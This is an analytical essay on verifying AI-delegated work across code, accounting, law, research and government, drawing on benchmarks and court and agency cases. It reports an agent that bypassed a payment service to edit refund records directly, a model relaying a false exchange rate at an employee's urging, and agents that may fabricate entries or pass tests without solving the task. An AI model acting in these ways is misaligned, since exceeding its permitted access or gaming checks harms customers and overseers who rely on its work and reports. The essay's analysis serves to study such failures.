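Work has an agreed right answer if people who know the field would accept and reject the same results. Two accountants who add up the same ledger should get the same total, but good lawyers may disagree about which argument gives a client the best chance. A lawyer who dislikes the AI system's choice of argument has therefore not necessarily found an error.

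A check is easy if it takes much less time or skill than the work itself. If checking takes as long as doing the task by hand, delegating the task saves time only if people skip the check.

Quick feedback shows people how the work turned out while they can still act on it. A faulty program may crash within seconds of starting, but a badly worded contract clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute ten years later. Until then, the lawyer who delegated the drafting has no reason to trust the AI system less.

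A check is repeatable if it gives the same result on the same work and someone can rerun it after every change. A good test suite meets both conditions. Human judgement is less consistent, as METR's review of pull requests showed. Someone also has to reread a long report each time an agent revises it, and few people read the fourth version as carefully as the first.

People can see an error when it changes how the work looks, as when a bridge sags. But a wrong dose in a neatly printed table looks just like the right one.

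Being able to undo an action limits the harm from an error found late, but it doesn't help anyone find the error. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collects users' reports of failed delegation, describes an agent that treated a change in another system as a one-off glitch and began editing refund records directly in the database, bypassing the payment service. A backup could restore the records, but by the time anyone noticed the error, customers might have waited weeks for money that the database listed as refunded.

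People can improve some of these properties by preparing for the check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a programming problem. A law firm could require the agent to attach the relevant passage to every citation. Preparation helps less when a question has many right answers. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a person can check many answers against a list of famous ones but still has to look up the rest.

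### Five pieces of work

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the person checking knows the field.

| Work | Agreed answer | Cheap check | Quick feedback | Repeatable check | Errors show | Chance to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a good test suite | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Usually |
| Spreadsheet | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Seldom | Usually |
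| Legal brief, citations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | When looked up | Before filing |
| Legal brief, argument | No | No | No | No | Seldom | Before filing |
| Mathematical result with a machine-checked proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Usually |
| Mathematical result without one | Yes | No | No | Partly | Seldom | Usually |
| Research paper | Partly | No | No | Partly | Seldom | Slowly |
| Policy forecast | In time | No | No | No | In time | Seldom |

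A spreadsheet is close to code. It recalculates at once, shows an error message if a formula divides by zero, and can include checks, such as a cell that compares two totals. But a wrong input produces a result that looks as normal as a right one. In a test scenario from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a finance employee falsely claims that the approved exchange rate from dollars to euros has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, only an outside feed can show such a change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless told a second agent to enter 0.88. That agent changed the file and confirmed that it now held the new value, but this didn't show that the rate was correct. The same error in a spreadsheet would convert $100,000 to 88,000 euros instead of 92,000, and every formula would still work.

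Some parts of a legal brief are easier to verify than others. A search can show within a minute whether a cited case exists. Checking whether the case supports the point takes longer, because someone has to read it. The argument as a whole has no correct answer to check it against. The judge's decision comes months later, and losing doesn't prove that the argument was bad, because the client may have had a weak case and nobody can rerun the hearing with a different brief.

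Mathematicians agree on what counts as a correct proof, but checking one can take a long time unless a computer can do it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. If an expert needs a week to check each manuscript, 100 of them would take her about two years. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician who reads one of these still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem she cares about, but she can leave the steps to the computer. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

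A computer can check some parts of a research paper, but only an expert can judge others. Feng and Liu cite an evaluation in which a substantial fraction of The AI Scientist's experiments failed because of coding errors. Those failures are easier to notice than an experiment that runs perfectly but doesn't answer the question, because an experiment that doesn't run produces no result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave questions from unpublished research to agents using Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate. The authors had studied these questions themselves, so they could judge the results much better than most people who delegate research.

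A policy forecast is the hardest of the five to verify. Suppose an AI system predicts that a new rent subsidy has a 70 percent chance of reducing evictions within three years. Nobody can compare the forecast with the outcome until the three years are over, and even then a rise in evictions would not prove it wrong, because it allowed a 30 percent chance that evictions would not fall. A record of many forecasts helps, but it takes a long time to build. If events that the system rates at 70 percent happen 60 percent of the time, it takes about 80 independent forecasts before the difference exceeds what chance would usually produce. The government will have acted on the early forecasts long before then. A reader can still check the data and arithmetic behind a forecast as soon as it is made, and this may catch the crudest errors.

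### Accuracy outside programming

DELEGATE-52, which Microsoft Research published in April 2026, provides the most useful evidence on whether greater accuracy makes up for weaker checks. The benchmark consists of ten round trips, each an editing job followed by its inverse. Its 310 sets of materials come from fields including crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each set has a real document of roughly 1,500 to 4,000 words, some related files that the model does not need, and five to ten pairs of jobs.

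Laban and colleagues wrote a separate program for each field to extract a document's content and compare it with the original's. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not. General methods, including an AI judge, could not replace these programs because their scores agreed only moderately with the programs' scores.

The 19 models lost half of the content on average, about twice as much as the best three. But on Python, 17 of the 19 finished without meaningful loss. A model counted as "ready" for a field if it still scored at least 98 out of 100 after twenty jobs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. In more than 80 percent of the combinations of model and field, at least a fifth of the content ended up lost or wrong.

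The models had no tools in the main experiment, so they did not do better on Python by running the code. One explanation, based on Wei's law, is that companies can train models more effectively on code because a computer can grade it automatically. Laban and colleagues make a similar connection, and they found that models also did better on other highly structured material, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules. But structured documents may be easier to copy, and AI companies can find enormous amounts of Python to train on. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

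When editing documents, the models were less accurate in most of the fields where checking is also hard, so the results give no sign that greater accuracy makes up for weaker checks outside programming. DELEGATE-52 did not have people check the edited documents, so it cannot show how many of the errors they would have missed.

The benchmark also covers only edits that can be exactly reversed, which excludes jobs such as summarising a contract or improving the style of a letter. The scores may be slightly too high even for the jobs it includes. In about one in six of the steps that an AI judge examined, the model had attempted only part of the job, which probably made the edit easier to reverse.

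### How the damage builds up

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding over long workflows. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 percent after one round trip and 80.9 percent after ten. If every trip had destroyed the same fraction of what was left, its score after ten would have been about 72 percent (0.968¹⁰).

| Model | Score after 2 jobs | After 20 jobs at a constant rate | After 20 jobs, measured |
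|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |

Errors accumulated in all three cases, but more slowly than a constant rate would imply. One likely reason is that some documents were much harder than others. Suppose a model never damages half of its documents but destroys 6.4 percent of what remains of each of the others on every trip. The average score is 96.8 after the first trip and about 76 after the tenth, when the undamaged documents still score 100 and the others score about 52.

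The losses continued when the researchers extended the experiment to 100 jobs. GPT 5.4's score fell below 60, although it was only repeating edits it had already done. It also lost more of longer documents. After twenty jobs, it kept 91.4 percent of the content of documents of about 750 words, but only 59.9 percent for documents ten times as long. Removing the unneeded files raised its final score on the standard task from 71.5 to 77.8, so people who delegate editing may get better results if they give the model only what it needs.

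About 80 percent of the losses came from a few large failures, single round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5 percent of runs had such a failure in the first two jobs, but 38 percent had one by the end. Someone who tries the model on one or two jobs will therefore probably see it do well. If she then stops checking, as people often do with a system that is usually right, she may miss a later failure that ruins the document.

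### Better tools and newer models

Many people now delegate to agents with tools rather than to a model alone. Laban and colleagues tested four OpenAI models with tools that could read files, write files and run code. All four scored lower with the tools than without them, by 6 points on average, though GPT 5.4 lost only about 3. The researchers describe their agent setup as basic rather than optimised.

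In a Hacker News comment, Simon Willison was suspicious of this result from Laban and colleagues' paper. A model that edits a file by rewriting all of it has to reproduce everything it was not asked to change. Many coding agents can instead replace a single passage and leave the rest alone. The models in the experiment could also have done this by running code, and the better ones ran code more often. GPT 5.4 did so for 45 percent of its edits, and GPT 4.1 for 10 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence about well-designed agents, though it is good evidence about simple ones.

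The researchers later addressed the criticism in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They call the benchmark a stress test with limited human checking between steps and say it did not measure whether users got what they wanted. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 percent, and at less than 1 percent on average for Python. They also say current commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and field-specific tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figures for how much these measures help.

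Models were improving quickly when the researchers ran DELEGATE-52. GPT-4o kept 14.7 percent of the content, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5 percent. Later models would probably do better. Signal65, an industry analyst firm, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of 280 office-style agent jobs in the firm's own test, which counted a job as complete only if all of it was right. The model also invented answers to 0.7 percent of the questions whose answers weren't in the documents, compared with 7.6 percent for Claude Opus 5. These jobs differ from DELEGATE-52's chains of edits, so the results can't be converted into a score on that benchmark.

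Research on related tasks suggests that long chains of edits remain difficult for AI systems. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested seven systems in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own stored notes. The tests included the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and every system got worse in at least one setting. In *DocOps* (2026), agents did substantially worse when a task had more steps that depended on one another or when they had to preserve a document's structure. They repeatedly failed to check whether an edit made sense for the task.

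A high average score can also hide results that nobody could use. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) gives each edited Office file a score out of 100 and a strict pass-or-fail grade. OpenAI's Codex scored 90 on each of the first four of the paper's 50 easy tasks but failed all four.

### Human errors, strong checks and untested code

People make mistakes too, and DELEGATE-52 measures models against error-free work rather than against a person's work. A clerk who split and merged a ledger ten times by hand would probably also misplace a few entries. In *The hidden corruption tax of AI delegation*, the software developer Julien Danjou argues that programmers solved this problem for human workers twenty years ago with continuous integration and linters (programs that flag suspicious code), and that AI systems need the same checks.

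His advice works well for material with a fixed format, such as a ledger, where a short program can list every entry that has changed. But no linter can detect that a legal brief is missing its strongest argument. Delegation can also increase the amount of work to check. If an agent writes twenty times as many letters as a clerk with the same error rate, it sends out twenty times as many faulty ones, and the supervisor has no extra time to find them.

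Some fields have checks that can be stronger than software tests. Bookkeepers enter every transaction in two accounts whose totals must match, engineers load-test bridges before they open, and drug companies run controlled trials. A drug trial can give far better evidence than most test suites, but it is expensive and takes years, so it is practical for checking one important claim but not the hundred memos an AI agent can draft in an afternoon.

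The objection still shows that code is not always easier to verify than other work. A bank reconciliation, for example, may be easier to verify than a website's security. The third step of the argument would be more accurate if it said that most other work lacks an easy, repeatable check for the errors that matter. DELEGATE-52 covers only document editing, so it can't show how much paid work lacks such a check.

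Tests also can't check much of what people want from software. A test suite can't establish that customers will understand a new checkout page, or that the company should have built it. Tests reveal little about how much unnecessary work an agent leaves for the next person who reads the code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured how much code models changed beyond what a fix required. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 both solved about 86 percent of the tasks, but Gemini made about 50 percent more unnecessary changes than Grok. A more explicit instruction roughly halved the unnecessary changes for both models.

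Someone reviewing a large code change is in much the same position as someone reading a long report. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* asked a coding agent to fix a couple of bugs in a small personal task app, and got back a change so large that it was hard to tell which parts needed review.

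## Checking business and professional work

Accountants, auditors and lawyers checked one another's work long before AI systems could do any of it, and most of their methods work the same way whether a person or an AI system did the job. The strongest methods compare the work with a record and give a definite answer, while the weakest rely on someone's overall opinion.

### Books that have to balance

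Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two accounts, as a debit in one and a credit in the other, so total debits must equal total credits. Suppose the charity treasurer's agent records a $400 payment to a printer. It should add $400 to printing costs and take $400 from the bank account. If it enters the payment only in the bank account, the totals differ by $400 and the software reports the difference immediately. If it enters the $400 under travel instead of printing, the totals still match, as they did with the misfiled train ticket.

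The totals also match if the agent misreads the invoice and records $40 in both accounts. Reconciliation, which compares the books with the bank statement, catches this error because the bank paid out $400. The statement is an independent check because the agent's misreading can't have changed it. But it doesn't show what the payment was for, so reconciliation misses the printing bill recorded under travel. It also misses a duplicate payment if the charity paid the printer twice, since both payments appear in the books and on the statement. Many companies prevent double payments by paying an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery note that they haven't already used for another payment.

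An agent that never drops an entry may still put entries in the wrong place. Laban and colleagues found that GPT 5.2 preserved slightly less of a document when the editing job involved classifying material or splitting and merging files, although the correlations were very weak (about −0.08). An agent told only to make the books balance could also invent a $400 entry to do it, much as a coding agent can pass a test without solving the problem. The treasurer should look at the list of adjustments as well as the final totals.

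### Citations that do not exist

A source check means opening the document cited for a claim to see whether it exists and supports the claim. Court filings are the best record of what happens when people skip this check, because opposing lawyers look for errors and judges publish their decisions. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists decisions about AI-invented material, usually fake citations, in his public database *AI Hallucination Cases*. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

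Among the US entries, 885 involve people who represented themselves and 587 involve lawyers, and some record only a warning, so the database's total of 2,184 is not a count of punished lawyers. The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors went unnoticed. The number of US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Some of that rise may be due to judges and opponents checking filings more carefully.

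Looking up a case is quick, but false citations still reach judges. One reason is that people mistake other kinds of review for checking the citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his reply contained another false citation.

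The specialised research tools that some lawyers trust also invent material, even though they look up real cases before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent. The tools have probably improved since then, but in April 2026 a US appeals court warned that the risk remained, in a case involving a lawyer who had used one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel.

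People without a lawyer may not know that an AI system can invent a case. In Canada, they account for 83 percent of the decisions reviewed by Lexum, a legal publisher, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). Penalties are usually mild. In 77 percent of the Canadian proceedings, the court gave only a warning or recorded no sanction. Among US entries that involve a lawyer and a sum of money, the median is $3,000. That may be too little to make checking seem worthwhile to a lawyer who files many briefs and expects the AI system to be right.

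Confirming that a case exists also finds only some of the errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analyzed 3,609 errors. In 53 percent the case was invented, in 26 percent a real case did not say what the filing claimed, and in 20 percent the quotation was false. The last two kinds, almost half of the errors, could pass a check that only searched for the case's name.

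Someone has to read the cited decision to catch the remaining errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

An invented citation does more damage in a judge's order, which can take effect before an opponent can object. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order by a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of a law and relied on statements from people who did not exist. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the judge said the draft should never have been published. In October 2026 an appeals court removed him from the case.

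### Checking a sample

If the lawyer in the New York case had looked up just ten of the 60 citations, chosen at random, he would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 14 invented cases. Auditors also check a sample when there is too much work to check in full.

Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If someone checks *n* randomly chosen invoices, the probability that all of them are correct is about 0.98ⁿ. The table compares this with a case where the agent mishandles only one supplier's 40 invoices.

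| Invoices checked | Chance of finding no error if 200 are wrong | Chance of finding no error if 40 are wrong | Errors found on average if 200 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 1 |
| 150 | 5% | 55% | 3 |
| 500 | Below 0.1% | 13% | 10 |

A clean sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence, while a clean sample of 150 makes an error rate of 2 percent unlikely. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of invoices, so a company with a million invoices could also use a sample of 150. Sampling is thus one of the few checks that remain practical as an agent's output grows.

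The last column shows the main limitation of sampling, which estimates how many invoices are wrong but leaves nearly all the wrong ones in place. With a sample of 150, the company finds about three errors and still has about 197. It then has to either work out what the three have in common and search for similar cases, or redo the whole batch. If all three come from one supplier who bills in euros, the search is quick.

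The calculation also assumes that the person checking recognises every wrong invoice she sees. If she notices only half of them, the chance that she finds no errors in a sample of 150 rises from 5 to 22 percent. She may miss more after approving dozens of correct invoices in a row.

A purely random sample is as likely to include an invoice for $5 as one for $500,000. If 10,000 invoices total $5 million and one of them is for $500,000, a sample of 50 has only a 0.5 percent chance of including it. Auditors often pick random dollars instead of random invoices and check the invoice each dollar belongs to. Picking 50 random dollars would give them about a 99.5 percent chance of checking the large invoice. But this method is poor at finding amounts that are too low. If the agent recorded the $500,000 invoice as $500, the sample would be very unlikely to include it.

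An auditor can also sample the figures in a long report, because each one is right or wrong regardless of the others, but the report has only one recommendation, so she can't sample that.

### Asking experts which version is better

Experts can judge the quality of work that has no agreed right answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses expert judgment to measure how well AI models do professional work. OpenAI's benchmark contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

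For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the instructions and ranked two or more finished versions without being told who had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The anonymity was imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes named itself. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 71 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These are a vendor's results on its own benchmark. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) doesn't include GDPval.

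The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether a paying client would accept work done by AI agents. Its 240 real freelance projects, in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis, took people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compared each AI-made version with the one the freelancer had delivered and judged whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

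That result is a year old, and newer agents may do much better. But agents failed almost all of these projects in the same months that models came close to parity on GDPval. The freelance projects were longer and often involved video or three-dimensional design, whereas the GDPval tasks came with all the context they needed. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A manager who writes a two-line request is therefore unlikely to get results as good as those on GDPval.

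Many of the failures in the *Remote Labor Index* were also easy for a client without expertise to see. About 18 percent of the failed projects had corrupted or unusable files, and more than a third were incomplete.

### A preference is not an error check

An expert can prefer one report to another without finding the errors in either. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for advice on opening a second warehouse and receives two reports. The first is clear and well argued but mistakes the yearly rent for the monthly rent, so the rent looks twelve times as high as it is. The second is badly organised but has the right rent. A reader who doesn't check the lease may well prefer the first. If both reports had the wrong rent, the reader would still pick one as the better report.

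Judging professional work is partly a matter of opinion. In GDPval, pairs of human experts agreed on 71 percent of the comparisons. If every comparison had a winner, a coin toss would match an expert half the time. The experts also considered style and layout, on which competent people differ, so their disagreement doesn't mean they were careless. They should agree much more often about whether a column of figures adds up.

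A preference also doesn't show how much harm an error could do, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate how serious the failures were in cases where GPT-5 had lost to the human. The experts most often judged the work usable but weaker. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 percent that were "catastrophic", a category that covered work such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23 percent, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

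GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, so roughly 2 percent of all its deliverables were rated dangerous. Nobody rated the deliverables that won, which could have included a persuasive report with a dangerous mistake. A company that uses the model a thousand times would learn little about its risk from the win rate alone.

Expert review is also expensive. Experts needed 109 minutes on average to judge a deliverable that would have taken 404 minutes to make. If the expert tries the AI model once and does the task herself whenever the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

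*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the time to do the task by hand and *w* the share of outputs that are good enough. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes and *w* was 39 percent, which gives about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person if nobody reviewed its work, but only 1.12 times as fast with review. Below a *w* of about 28 percent, the expert would save time by not using the model at all.

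Newer models win more often, so the saving should now be larger. But the formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It may also understate the review time, because the graders could compare several versions of the same task, while a manager who has delegated a report has only one.

### Rubrics and AI judges

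A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. The warehouse report might earn two points for stating the yearly rent and three for comparing at least two sites. A rubric makes grading more consistent because the grader answers many small questions instead of one large one. In HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health.

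People rarely have time to apply so many criteria, so they often use an AI judge, an AI model that grades AI output. The judge typically gets the task, the finished work and the rubric, and decides whether the work meets each criterion. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, and OpenAI adjusts for length in its GPT-6 Astra results on a newer test, HealthBench Professional. Astra scored 63.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.4 percent, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that AI models recognise and favour their own writing. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 favoured Astra, which is a different model, but a buyer could reasonably want a second judge from another company.

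A rubric can check only what its author included. If the criterion is "states the yearly rent", a report with the wrong rent still meets it. If the criterion is "gives the yearly rent as $120,000", the judge can catch the error, but only if someone has looked up the rent in the lease. Software tests also need a source for the right answer.

AI judges can look almost as reliable as people at predicting which version of a piece of work an expert would prefer. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But predicting which version an expert would prefer doesn't establish that the version is correct.

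DELEGATE-52, in which even the best models corrupted about a quarter of the documents they edited, tests more directly whether an AI judge notices errors. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 compare original documents with edited versions and rate from 0 to 100 how well the edits preserved the meaning. They compared its ratings for 9,851 pairs with the scores from the benchmark's specialised programs.

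The rank correlation between the AI judge's ratings and the programs' rankings was 0.63 overall, where 1 would mean both put the documents in the same order. Some cases were easy because the edited document was obviously too short or too long. When the researchers kept only documents within 20 percent of the original length, the correlation fell to 0.47. The judge's ratings then explained about 22 percent of the variance in the programs' rankings (0.47²), and no other general method did better. Simple measures of how much of the text matched reached about 0.40, only a little below the AI judge.

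The judge tended to give high ratings to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors. The strongest models mostly cause this kind of damage. A newer judge might do better, and asking it to compare each amount separately might also help.

AI checks are more useful for faults that anyone would recognise on sight, which a model can find without verifying the figures in a file. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its finished files to images and inspect them, and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDF files, disappeared, and the share of its slide decks with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent. The instructions also raised its win rate by five percentage points.

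### Who pays for poor output

If people don't check a report they delegated to AI, the next reader often has to. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2025) defines "workslop" as AI-made work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40 percent said they had received some in the past month. Those who had received it spent nearly two hours on average dealing with each case, for example by working out what the sender meant or redoing the work.

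The researchers valued this time at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people where 41 percent are affected, the cost is about $9 million a year (4,100 × $186 × 12). About half of the recipients also thought less of the sender's ability.

These figures are based on employees' own estimates, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how AI affects the time their work takes. The respondents also decided for themselves what counted as workslop and whether AI had made it. Some would have received poor reports from the same colleagues before AI existed. BetterUp, the company behind the research, sells coaching to employers.

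Workday, which sells personnel and accounting software, similarly reported in January 2026 that correcting and rewriting AI output took up nearly 40 percent of the time that employees saved by using AI. Workday asked a different question, so its survey doesn't replicate the workslop figures, and it too relies on what people remember. Both surveys suggest that a company could overestimate its gains if it counts only the hours that the senders save, but neither shows that AI wastes more time than it saves.

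The harm can also reach people outside the company. In the New York trademark case, the judge entered a default judgment against the client because of the lawyer's conduct, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. Eight months later, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, has said courts now have to verify the references in filings one by one, according to Droit-inc. Public employees have to do that work, though they had no part in the decision to use AI.

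### Where these checks are good enough

Business checks are adequate when someone compares the work, before acting on it, with an independent record that would reveal the errors that matter. Supplier payments usually qualify because the order, the delivery note and the bank statement come from different people, and a company can normally recover a mistaken payment. Copying customer details from forms into a database also qualifies if an occasional wrong entry does little harm, because checking a sample shows whether the error rate is acceptable. For these jobs, checking may be as reliable as an ordinary software test suite.

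Checking an AI system's citations requires someone to read the sources, but this takes much less time than doing the research again. The reader needs to check every citation rather than a sample, because one invented case among 60 can harm a client.

There is no known easy way to check some common tasks, such as deciding whether to buy a company, choosing a negotiating strategy or assessing an employee. The facts in such work are often easy to verify, but a careful reader can confirm every figure in the warehouse report and still not know whether the shop should open the warehouse. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a source check covers only what is in the report, so it can't reveal a cheaper building that was left out of it.

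The most dependable check for this kind of work is to have an expert answer the same question without seeing the AI system's answer. That costs about as much as doing the work by hand, and if the answers differ, the company still has to find out why. It is cheaper to have someone who knows the business list, before reading the report, which facts would change the decision and which alternatives the report must consider. That person may forget the same things as the AI system, but can no longer be persuaded by good writing that the items on the list don't matter.

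## Checking AI work in government

A claimant whose benefit stops by mistake can't take her claim to another benefits office, whereas a customer overcharged by an online shop can buy elsewhere next time. The claimant also had no say in whether the office uses an AI system. She may not be able to see the error either, because a letter can state her new payment without showing how the system calculated it.

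Public bodies also pay suppliers and cite sources, so the checks that businesses use work there too. These checks help less when the right answer is a legal or political judgement. A benefit claim may depend on whether two people who share a flat are a couple, which a bank statement can't settle. Officials can look up what a hospital contract costs, but whether the hospital can do without it depends on what they think the hospital is for.

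| Task | What a checker can compare the work with | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising and drafting | The documents it cites | What to leave out |
| Analysing a public consultation | A person's reading of the same responses | How much weight each view deserves |
| Deciding who can get a benefit | Pay slips, bank records and the law | Disputed facts and unclear rules |
| Reviewing contracts | Contract and payment records | Which services the agency needs |
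| Writing rules | Existing law and evidence about the problem | What the rule should achieve |

### A report with invented sources

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte on the system of penalties for jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. According to Fortune (2025), the report cited academic papers that do not exist and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

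Before publication, Deloitte and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations missed references that a search would have exposed. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media. An email from the department shows that it demanded an explanation from Deloitte the same day, after a journalist asked about the errors. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October, and CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded more than A$97,000, roughly 22 percent of a contract worth about A$440,000.

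Rudge knew the field well enough to recognise that the sources were wrong. A government report on a more obscure subject might not have such a reader, and officials could rely on it for years.

### A list of contracts to cancel

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and depends on tens of thousands of contracts. In February 2025, President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined the review in March as part of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting project. By his second day he had written a script that used an AI model to read each contract and label those the VA could do without as "munchable".

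ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the script and the flagged contracts from a source and published its findings in June 2025. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and an instruction to spare "direct patient care", with no explanation of how the VA works or which services the law requires. The model flagged a core part of the VA's own purchasing system. The model also flagged a contract for internet service, ProPublica reports in a companion article.

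Some of the errors were easy to check. The model valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in public databases, and anyone who sorted the list by price would have seen the same figure more than a thousand times. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected such errors, but correcting a contract's price does not show whether a hospital needs the service.

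Human review was the check on that judgement. Lavingia said nobody cancelled a contract without it, and the VA said contracting experts and senior staff had reviewed the decisions. It is hard to tell how thorough the reviews were. In a round before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA did not explain how it reached its decisions, so this does not prove that the script caused the cancellations.

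Outsiders also struggled to find out what the VA had decided. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that the VA had not disclosed AI's role in choosing the contracts, although Lavingia had posted a version of his script online. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had listed. A hospital that did not know a model had read the contract could complain about losing a service, but could not point to the model's misreading.

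### A plan to draft safety rules

An error in a regulation can affect everyone who must follow it or relies on it for protection. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's top lawyer said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough".

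The plan was for staff to correct the drafts, which one employee took to mean proofreading the machine's output. In the demonstration, Gemini wrote something that looked like a proposed rule, but one attendee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. A rule writer would notice that omission at once but might miss a plausible safety limit that conflicts with another regulation. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

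ProPublica's evidence comes from internal records and six employees, and it concerns a plan. One employee said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, but the rule was still unpublished at the time, so outsiders could not check it for errors. Two senior technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

Draft rules are hard to check partly because a rule specifies what other people's work must meet. An inspector can compare a pipeline with the regulation, but someone checking the regulation itself has to know the law, the engineering and what the government wants to achieve. Staff who use Gemini to find related rules still do that checking themselves, but staff who start from a finished draft may see only the options it contains.

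### Sorting responses to consultations

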